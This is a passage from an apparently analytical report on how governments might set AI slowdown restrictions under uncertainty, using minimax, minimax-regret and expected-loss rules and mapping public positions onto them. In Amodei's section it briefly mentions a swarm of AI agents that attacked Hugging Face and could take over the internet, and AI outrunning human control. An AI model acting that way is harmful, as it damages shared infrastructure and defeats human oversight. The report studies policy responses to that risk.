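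If we leave feedback out for now, the loss from doing nothing is x², where x is the gap. With k = 1 and no uncertainty, the loss from a pause of size 10 is (x − 10)², which is smaller once the gap exceeds 5. With σ = 0.5, the pause adds a variance of 0.25 × 100 = 25 to the average loss, so pausing is better only once the gap exceeds 6.25. At a gap of 6, for example, doing nothing has a loss of 36, while pausing has an average loss of 16 + 25 = 41.

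Feedback again lowers the trigger, which is the size of today's gap above which the pause is worthwhile. In general, the trigger equals half the size of the pause divided by the best u/x for a measure of adjustable size.

| Assumption | Today's gap must exceed |
|---|---|
| Certainty benchmark, ρ = 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Both unknowns, T = 1 | 5.2 |
| Both unknowns, T = 5 | 4.0 |

These triggers are close together, but the actions on either side of them are very different. When advisers estimate the gap at 4.5, the government should pause if it cannot act again for five periods and do nothing if it can act again after one. To outsiders, a disagreement about the legislative calendar would look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

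A sharp switch of this kind also appears in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026), which designs rules for AI agents, not governments. The rules assume the worst over a set of possible environments, and the set shrinks as the agent learns. In the paper's example, an agent must cross a bridge by sprinting or crawling, and it falls if it sprints in hostile surroundings. It loses 1 point for sprinting, 20 for crawling and 1,000 for falling, and gains 100 for reaching the far side. The agent crawls until it is 98.3% sure that its surroundings are benign, and then sprints.

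The agent's fear of error doesn't affect that threshold, because the worst case it imagines lowers the value of sprinting and crawling equally. An agent that maximised its expected reward would also switch at 98.3%. The threshold is high because a fall is much worse than a slow crossing. Similarly, a minister's estimate of how bad an uncontrolled gap would be can matter more in deciding whether to pause than which of the two decision rules the minister uses.

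### The assumptions that matter most

The amplification comes partly from the squared loss. If harm were proportional to the size of the gap, the best restriction in the example would be 10.7 at every horizon. The gap would still compound when ρ is 1.6, but harm would no longer grow faster than the gap. The squared loss could also exaggerate the harm from the largest gaps. If humans have already lost control of AI at a gap of 20, a gap of 40 may not be four times as bad.

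Other loss functions can have the opposite effect. In *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, de Zeeuw and Zemel model a pollutant whose damage could suddenly jump to a higher level at an unknown time. The risk of the jump leads to precautionary policy in their model, but they describe the results of earlier catastrophe models as ambiguous. Such results can go either way partly because nobody has a reason to hold back if the catastrophe will happen regardless.

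Whether ρ and the effect are independent matters more than the horizon. If they are dependent, the best u/x is E(effect × ρS)/E(effect² × S). The next table compares the original example with two extreme cases in which knowing ρ would reveal the effect.

| Relation between feedback and effect | Best restriction, T = 1 | Best restriction, T = 5 | Expected loss, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 9.6 | 12.6 | 1,865 |
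| Restriction works better when feedback is strong | 11.2 | 10.7 | 9 |
| Restriction works worse when feedback is strong | 8.0 | 25.5 | 1,503 |

A cap on computing power probably belongs in the last row. If research cannot do without more chips, a fixed supply keeps ρ low and a cap works well. If AI researchers can make up for missing chips, ρ is high and the cap is weak. Whitfill and Wu's data could not distinguish these two cases. Onatski and Stock's bad scenario for a central bank has the same structure. A government relying on the cap would need a restriction about twice the benchmark, and if feedback were weak it would overshoot by 30.

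A limit on how much research AI systems may do by themselves probably belongs in the middle row. Feedback is strong when AI labour contributes a great deal to research, which is also when limiting that labour removes the most. The best restriction is then slightly below the benchmark, and the expected loss almost disappears. The figure of 9 is too optimistic, since no real measure would track feedback perfectly. Even so, choosing an instrument that works when it is most needed reduces the loss far more than adjusting the strength of one that does not. The limit would also have to be enforceable, and companies can hide what their AI systems do more easily than a data centre.

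The model includes no loss from restriction itself. If a restriction of u also adds u² to the loss, the best response at T = 1 falls from 9.6 to 5.3, below the benchmark, which falls to 6. At T = 5, the best response falls only from 12.6 to 12.3, still above the benchmark of 11.1, because a one-time loss is small relative to a gap that compounds for five periods. A loss that recurred every year would matter more.

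Developers also do not react in the model, so the gap stays at 10 whatever the government plans to do. If they did react, Dupraz and colleagues' cautiousness bias could work against any attenuated response that developers foresaw, including the response of 9.6 at T = 1.

### Epidemics

Economists have already studied one self-reinforcing process with an uncertain remedy. Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis, in *Epidemic responses under uncertainty*, a 2023 paper prompted by COVID-19, combine a standard model of infection with a simple economy. A planner decides what share of the population to quarantine without knowing four numbers:

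- how many people each carrier infects at the start (1.5 or 4.5)
- how many of the infected die (0.5% or 2%)
- how well quarantine prevents contact (35% or 65%)
- how much quarantine lowers the productivity of people still working (not at all, or substantially)

The possible combinations make 16 models. One planner weights them equally and maximises expected welfare. The other starts from equal weights but uses a form of robust control, in which the imagined opponent shifts weight towards the most damaging models. The outcomes below assume that the true values equal the averages.

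| | Equal weights | Fear of the worst models |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine at the start | None | About 25% of people |
| Peak | About 50%, in week 8 | Above 60%, around week 10 |
| End | About week 15 | Just before week 25 |
| Infected at the worst point | About 15% | Below 10% |
| Deaths | About 1.5% of the population | Lower by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points |

Fear of being wrong about contagion, death rates and the effectiveness of quarantine made the planner stricter. Fear of being wrong about the economic cost made it more lenient, but by less. Barnett and colleagues explain that the first effect is larger because deaths are permanent, while lost output recovers after the quarantine ends. They also checked whether the feared models were plausible and found that the detection-error probability never fell below 10%.

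Uncertainty about how well the remedy works strengthened the response here, the opposite of Brainard's result. Brainard's policymaker worries as much about a remedy working too well as about it working too badly. A quarantine that prevents more infections than expected does no comparable harm, so the planner worries mainly that it will be too weak. The restriction is 27 in the one-sided example for the same reason.

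The comparison with AI fails in at least two places. All 16 models start with a reproduction number, the epidemic's counterpart of ρ, above one, so the planner knows that the disease will spread if left alone. A government cannot be sure that ρ is above one for AI. Epidemics also end, because people become immune and the model assumes a vaccine will arrive after about a year on average. In addition, the table compares a fearful planner with one who already uses the expected-loss rule, so it does not measure how far either is from the certainty benchmark.

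The planner never learns the true numbers, and people do not change their behaviour in response to policy. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such reactions could reduce either the economic damage or the effect of the quarantine. They defend leaving out learning because data were poor and new variants kept arriving, which would also be a fair description of AI.

An earlier working paper, also called *Epidemic responses under uncertainty*, found a weakness in the robust policy. When the planner underestimated the disease at first, fear of error brought the quarantine closer to the right level. When the planner overestimated the disease, it began with roughly the right policy but failed to relax it as the epidemic receded. So a government that plans for the worst may be slow to lift a restriction even when it can, which undermines the assumption behind the restriction of 27.

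Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, argued that neither epidemiological nor macroeconomic models could produce a realistically optimal policy, because the data were too poor and nobody could predict how people would behave. He recommended adaptive diversification, which means using several policies at once and shifting towards the ones that work. American states could do this to some extent with AI laws, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so there would be few cases to compare.

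### Pollution

Pollution is closer to a gap that fades. *Pollution control with uncertain stock dynamics* (Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas, 2012) applies Hansen and Sargent's method to the precautionary principle, the idea that greater uncertainty calls for stronger preventive action. Slides on an early version, *When, and how, to be precautious* (2011), set out the model. The stock of pollution grows with emissions and decays at a constant rate, so its ρ is below one. Damage rises with the square of the stock. The government fears that pollution will build up faster than its model predicts.

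If the government can control only emissions, more doubt leads it to cut them further at every level of pollution. Amplification therefore does not require explosive growth, as the earlier example with ρ at 0.5 or 0.9 also showed. However, the government in this model knows exactly how much a cut in emissions lowers the stock, so nothing offsets the amplification.

The result changes when the government can also invest in limiting the damage from pollution. Greater doubt always raises that investment, but it need not lead to deeper emission cuts. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas varied the cost of the investment. When it was expensive, doubt led to deeper cuts. At a lower cost, doubt led to shallower cuts once pollution was high enough, and at the lowest cost they tried, it led to shallower cuts at every level of pollution. Where cuts became shallower, the investment was replacing some of them.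 When they fitted the model to climate change, they judged it very unlikely that doubt would lead to shallower cuts.

For AI, safeguards correspond to limiting the damage. A government can narrow the gap by slowing AI or by raising the pace that safeguards can match. If safeguards were cheap and quick to improve, doubt about ρ could be a reason to spend more on them and restrict AI less. We can learn little from climate change about whether they are, and nobody has estimated how much a given sum spent on safeguards would narrow the gap.

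### Models of AI policy

Nobody appears to have published a model that applies either Brainard's formula or robust control to a government's response to AI self-acceleration. The closest work is on how to regulate a company that knows more than its regulator.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a laboratory that learns about a technology's dangers as it develops it, and a regulator who doesn't know what the laboratory will learn or when. The laboratory wants to go further than society would, because it bears only part of the harm or collects an outsized share of the gains. The regulator chooses the policy that does best against the worst possible course of learning. That policy charges a fixed fee for entering the research, adds no further tax, and sets a hard limit on how far the research may go.

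A tax that rises steadily with research can do arbitrarily badly. In the worst case, the laboratory learns nothing for a while. Then each accident-free period reassures it just enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same belief would stop. A hard limit prevents this, and the regulator can adjust the limit as it learns more.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, which delays the technology but avoids the risk of scaling up something dangerous. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is now a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may have advanced by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path that would minimize the regulator's expected loss if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, so fear of what the laboratory might learn makes the cap neither tighter nor looser.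 Laboratories that go slower than the cap do so to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits society.

Among the policies with this worst-case guarantee, only the speed limit is one the regulator would never want to abandon later. This matters because it is hard to hold a government to its own promises about AI. A regulator using a speed limit does not need to commit itself in advance, unlike the central bank in Dupraz and colleagues' model.

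The result also holds if slowing down gives researchers time to make the technology safer, provided that making it safer gets harder as the technology grows. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's models contain neither of the two unknowns combined above. In both models, better AI does not speed up the arrival of still better AI, so there is no ρ, and a cap always binds exactly, so there is no uncertainty about k.

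Research using the expected-loss rule is no closer to a model with both unknowns. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on the best regulation of a transformative technology when everyone learns about it at a pace that nobody controls. They also describe a follow-up by Joshua Gans in which people learn only if they adopt the technology. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected size of the harm, update their estimate as evidence arrives, and adjust the system to stay within a risk budget. They apply this to one deployed AI system at a time, to make decisions about its data, hardware and models, not about how fast a whole industry should move.

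## Which worst case to guard against

In the combined model, adding the possibility that restrictions might widen the gap cut the minimax restriction from 16 to zero. This is a general weakness of worst-case rules, because their recommendations depend on which cases are considered, and people who argue about AI restrictions tend to consider different ones.

### How one more case changes the answer

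Suppose a government can choose no restriction, a moderate one or a strong one, and considers two cases. Under runaway progress, AI self-acceleration outstrips the safeguards unless the government slows it. Under ordinary progress, safeguards roughly keep up, and a restriction mostly delays useful technology. The losses are illustrative.

| Loss | No restriction | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
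| Runaway progress | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| Ordinary progress | 0 | 8 | 30 |
| Worst loss | 100 | 40 | 30 |

Under minimax, the government chooses the strong restriction, whose loss is at most 30. That maximum loss occurs under ordinary progress, so a worst-case rule does not always mean planning for the most frightening case.

Minimax regret selects the action whose largest regret across the cases is smallest. An action's regret in a case is its loss minus the loss of the best action available in that case. Under runaway progress, the best action loses 15 and the moderate restriction loses 40, so the moderate restriction has a regret of 25.

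| Regret | No restriction | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway progress | 85 | 25 | 0 |
| Ordinary progress | 0 | 8 | 30 |
| Largest regret | 85 | 25 | 30 |

The moderate restriction is best under minimax regret. Its loss under runaway progress is 40, all of which counts under minimax, but no action could have avoided 15 of that, so its regret is 25.

In another case, a rival country gains from the restriction, perhaps because its laboratories take the lead with weaker safeguards. If the rival gains modestly, the losses from no, moderate and strong restriction are 5, 45 and 90. If it gains a decisive advantage, the losses are 5, 110 and 150.

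| Cases on the list | Worst loss, no restriction | Worst loss, moderate | Worst loss, strong | Minimax | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway and ordinary progress | 100 | 40 | 30 | Strong | Moderate |
| The same, plus a modest rival gain | 100 | 45 | 90 | Moderate | Moderate |
| The same, plus a decisive rival gain | 100 | 110 | 150 | None | None |

The government's minimax choice goes from a strong restriction to a moderate one to none, even though the government has learned nothing about runaway or ordinary progress and has not claimed that the rival case is likely. The change from moderate to none happens when the moderate restriction's loss in the rival case passes 100, and nobody could estimate the harm from losing a technological lead well enough to tell 99 from 101.

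A different problem arises if the government considers a disaster that causes a loss of 200 whatever it does. Every action then has the same worst loss, so minimax cannot rank them. Barlevy notes that even fairly pessimistic policymakers might prefer another approach when policy has little effect on the worst case and a large effect on the others. Minimax regret avoids this problem because every action has zero regret in the hopeless case.

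Minimax regret has its own weakness, because its choice depends on the list of actions as well as the list of cases. In the first two cases, the government could also consider a total shutdown, which loses 0 under runaway progress and 80 under ordinary progress. The smallest loss under runaway progress would then be 0 instead of 15, so the moderate restriction's largest regret would rise to 40. The strong restriction's would stay at 30, and the government would switch to it. Adding a shutdown that nobody intends to order would change the choice between two other measures, and a lobbyist who understood the rule could use this.

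### What could shorten the list

Unlike Bellman's hiker, economic policymakers have to choose the set of possible models themselves, and Barlevy calls this set "an artificial construct." They rule out some models with certainty while including others that could hardly be distinguished from the excluded ones using data. Changing the set often changes the recommended policy.

Hansen and Sargent's detection-error probabilities were meant to limit the choice of worst case, but there are too few data on AI for this. Suppose software efficiency has just doubled in 12 months, and a government is considering two models of what comes next. In one, ρ is 1.15 and each doubling takes less time than the last. In the other, ρ is 0.87 and each takes longer. Suppose also that measurements of the doubling time are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, with independent errors. A statistician would then confuse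 the two models 37% of the time after one more doubling, 22% after two and 10% after three. Those three doublings take 27 months if progress is accelerating and 48 if it is slowing. A government that kept every model with a detection-error probability above 10% would have to plan for both for more than two years.

Present data cannot settle some disagreements between models. Two models may make the same predictions for the period when people still do much of the research, and differ only about what happens once AI does nearly all of it. Until then, their detection-error probability is 50% however many observations the government collects. There is also no data series on how other countries would respond if one restricted its own laboratories, because no leading AI country has done so strongly enough to find out.

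Physical limits exclude few models, since even the lowest of Davidson and Houlden's ceilings on efficiency leaves room for nearly everything people fear.

Considering more scenarios tends to lengthen the list of worst cases. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes ways the arrival of human-level AI could turn out badly, and warns that a measure against one scenario may amplify another. It singles out the tension between controlling AI and distributing it. For example, a licensing regime that keeps powerful AI in a few hands makes misuse by terrorists harder but abuse by those few easier. A government that added such abuse to the table would have another reason to avoid the strong restriction.

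In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock make a similar objection to the precautionary principle. They argue that it gives little guidance about what to regulate because it starts from uncertainty about the risks it is supposed to address.

### Whether to use probabilities anyway

Choosing which cases to put on the list is a crude judgement about likelihood, because a case left off is treated as impossible and every case on it has the same standing. A government that uses the expected-loss rule can instead give a case a probability of 1% or 10%. The next table shows how the best action under this rule depends on the probability of runaway progress, assuming that the rival's gain would be decisive and that ordinary progress has the remaining probability.

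| Chance of a decisive rival gain | No restriction is best if the chance of runaway progress is below | Strong restriction is best if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 47% |
| 1% | 13% | 47% |
| 10% | 26% | 51% |

Between the two thresholds, the moderate restriction is best. Adding the rival case changed the minimax choice from a strong restriction to none, but giving that case a probability of 1% barely moves the thresholds.

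The table also makes it easy to follow Sims's advice and ask which beliefs would justify the robust choice. A minister who wants the strong restriction because of the worst case can ask whether she thinks runaway progress is about as likely as not. If she puts the probability nearer 20%, she should either reconsider the restriction or decide that the table understates the losses. She doesn't need a precise figure, since 20% and 40% both lead to the moderate restriction.

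Published forecasts can help, but they seldom estimate what a minister needs to know, which is the chance of a runaway before she can next change the rules. Davidson and Houlden's rough 60% chance of acceleration, for example, assumes full automation. If she gave full automation a 30% chance of happening in that time, the chance of acceleration would be 18%. The chance of a runaway would be lower, since not every acceleration would become one.

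One objection to assigning probabilities is that people may have to invent them. Barlevy points out that treating every direction as equally likely seems neutral for the lost hiker, but is still an assumption about the odds. He also cites experiments, beginning with Becker and Brownson's in 1964, in which people offered Ellsberg's choices avoided the unknown odds, as Ellsberg had predicted. Barlevy argues that if people are genuinely uncomfortable inventing probabilities, advisers cannot objectively fault them for it.

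He also describes the expected-loss rule as assuming that the odds stay fixed whatever the decision-maker does. A hiker who believes in Murphy's Law expects the road to lie wherever he searches last. The hiker is being superstitious, but a rival government does choose after seeing what others have done. Analysts can let the probabilities depend on the action, but they then need to forecast the rival's decision at each level of restriction.

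Manski and Barlevy both regard the choice of rule as a personal matter. On that view, advisers cannot tell a minister that minimax is irrational or that ignorance obliges her to use it. Sims's test is still useful to a minister who distrusts probabilities, because it shows how far her beliefs would have to move before her choice changed.

### What each side fears

Most of the public argument about slowing AI is about which cases to consider. The participants do not name decision rules, so the rules matched to them below are this report's interpretation, which some of them would probably dispute.

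**Losing control.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing ability to build its successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also thinks that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable and with the same faults, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He believes that an extra year or two spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the danger. The unknowns he stresses are therefore ρ and how quickly safeguards improve with more time.

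Amodei also fears a rival. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes a speed limit on self-improvement instead. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), this could mean a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei combines this with limits on chip exports to China and, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, better protection against the theft of models. In the loss table, those measures would keep the rival's gain modest, which makes the moderate restriction the minimax choice. Amodei might object to the table itself, since he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed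 chance of disaster and thinks developers' choices determine how large the risk is.

Some critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks small. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Their position fits minimax if the list of cases includes no rival, but the expected-loss rule can also support it. Suppose the loss from runaway progress is 10,000 without a restriction and 9,000 with a moderate one, which only delays it. If there is no rival case, the expected-loss rule favours the strong restriction once the chance of runaway progress exceeds 0.3%. Their argument depends on a strong restriction working and on the harm from a rival being small by comparison.

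One worst case is being unable to act in time. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter does not call for a slowdown now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It refers to "the option to buy time" (Reece 2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter and said that acceleration might one day be so fast that the world would have to slow it.

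The signatories want government help partly because no company can easily slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation where each company gains by continuing while the others hold back, even if all would prefer to slow down together.

Winter and Bullock want governments to build the capacity to regulate before they know whether they will need it. They propose reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and testing of models before release. They expect these to cost taxpayers some money and AI companies very little. Because this capacity takes time to build, they argue, a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable may no longer be able to respond in proportion. In terms of the combined model, they want to shorten the time before a government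 can correct its policy. They also use expected-loss reasoning, assuming that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks and arguing that, with such high stakes, almost any measure that improves the odds is worth its cost.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, worry more about governments doing harm. They see good evidence that AI is moving towards automating its own research, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress. They are also unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides, especially if governments do it badly. They also fear that a public backlash will lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. They therefore stress uncertainty about k, including its sign.

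They accept only measures that would have little downside or clear benefits even if automated research never became dangerous, and that would not put more careful laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. One such measure is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main body for testing AI. If a danger threshold were crossed, they would have companies move people and chips from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI.

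Their criteria use "regret" only for the regret of acting when action proves unnecessary, but minimax regret also counts the regret of doing too little. A small preparatory measure can prevent enormous regret under runaway progress only if it makes a strong restriction possible later. Suppose preparing leads to a loss of 2 under ordinary progress and 7 if a rival makes a decisive gain. Under runaway progress, the loss is 25 if the later restriction comes in time and 90 if it comes too late. If it comes in time, preparing is the best choice under both minimax and minimax regret, even when the decisive rival gain is one of the cases considered. If it comes too late, preparing is little better than doing nothing.

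Preparing now and deciding later depends on whether a government can recognise runaway progress early, when the two models of doubling times are still hard to tell apart, and then has the power to act within months. Preparation could help with both, but how much is uncertain.

**Losing the race.** *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the administration sees AI leadership as central to its competition with China and light regulation as the way to keep it. Trump and his allies also consider the warnings overblown or self-serving.

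Each of those two arguments leads separately to no restriction in the loss table. If the list includes a decisive rival gain, minimax is enough to reach that result. If the warnings are overblown, the chance of runaway progress is low, and the expected-loss rule gives the same result. The administration has taken some account of the danger, since it negotiated the voluntary accord with AI companies. The new Congress could still pass a bill, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the White House's response as potentially chilly.

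Hendrycks and colleagues also put rivalry first, but they fear two outcomes of a race. The winner could use AI to dominate all other states, and a state that hurries could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. They cite precedents from the early nuclear age, when Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. They want states to make the threat of sabotage less dangerous by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside the centres.

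Their reasoning is the closest to minimax of the positions here, but a rival state, unlike Hansen and Sargent's imagined opponent, has its own interests and can be bargained with or threatened. Deterrence would work poorly if acceleration came mainly from better software running on existing chips, because foreign intelligence services would find that harder to detect than a new data centre.

**Restricting for nothing.** Sceptics doubt that the acceleration is happening or will last. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads AI's results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's steady index supports him, but METR's estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic came two months after his essay. The expected-loss rule favours no restriction if the probability of runaway progress is below 12%, even without a rival on the list, so a sceptic does not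 have to call such progress impossible. Light reporting duties would still suit many sceptics, since better data could prove them right.

| Position | Worst case feared | Unknown stressed | Decision rule it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar and Sanders | Permanent loss of control | Size of the loss | Minimax without a rival, or expected loss with a vast loss |
| Amodei | Loss of control, or an authoritarian lead | ρ, and what extra time buys | Minimax with a modest rival gain |
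| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Needing to slow down and being unable to | ρ | Minimax regret |
| Winter and Bullock | Acting after the chance has passed | When and how transformative AI arrives | Expected loss, counting the value of later choices |
| Fist and colleagues | Harmful regulation, or no preparation | k, including its sign | Minimax regret |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's dominance or accident | How rivals respond | Minimax against a real opponent |
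| Trump administration | China wins | Effect of restraint on the race | Minimax with a decisive rival gain, or expected loss with a low chance of runaway progress |
| Sceptics such as Naam | Lost benefits for no gain in safety | ρ, which they expect to be low | Expected loss with a low chance of runaway progress |

These positions differ more over the rival case than over decision rules, and it is the one case that governments could remove by agreement. If they did, a government using minimax would return to the strong restriction. Countries that distrust each other would need a way to check how each side uses its chips without exposing its secrets. Fist and colleagues describe several candidates, including chips that report what code they run and meters for inferring a data centre's work from its power use. None is mature, and they estimate that barely 50 people in the world are working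 on them.
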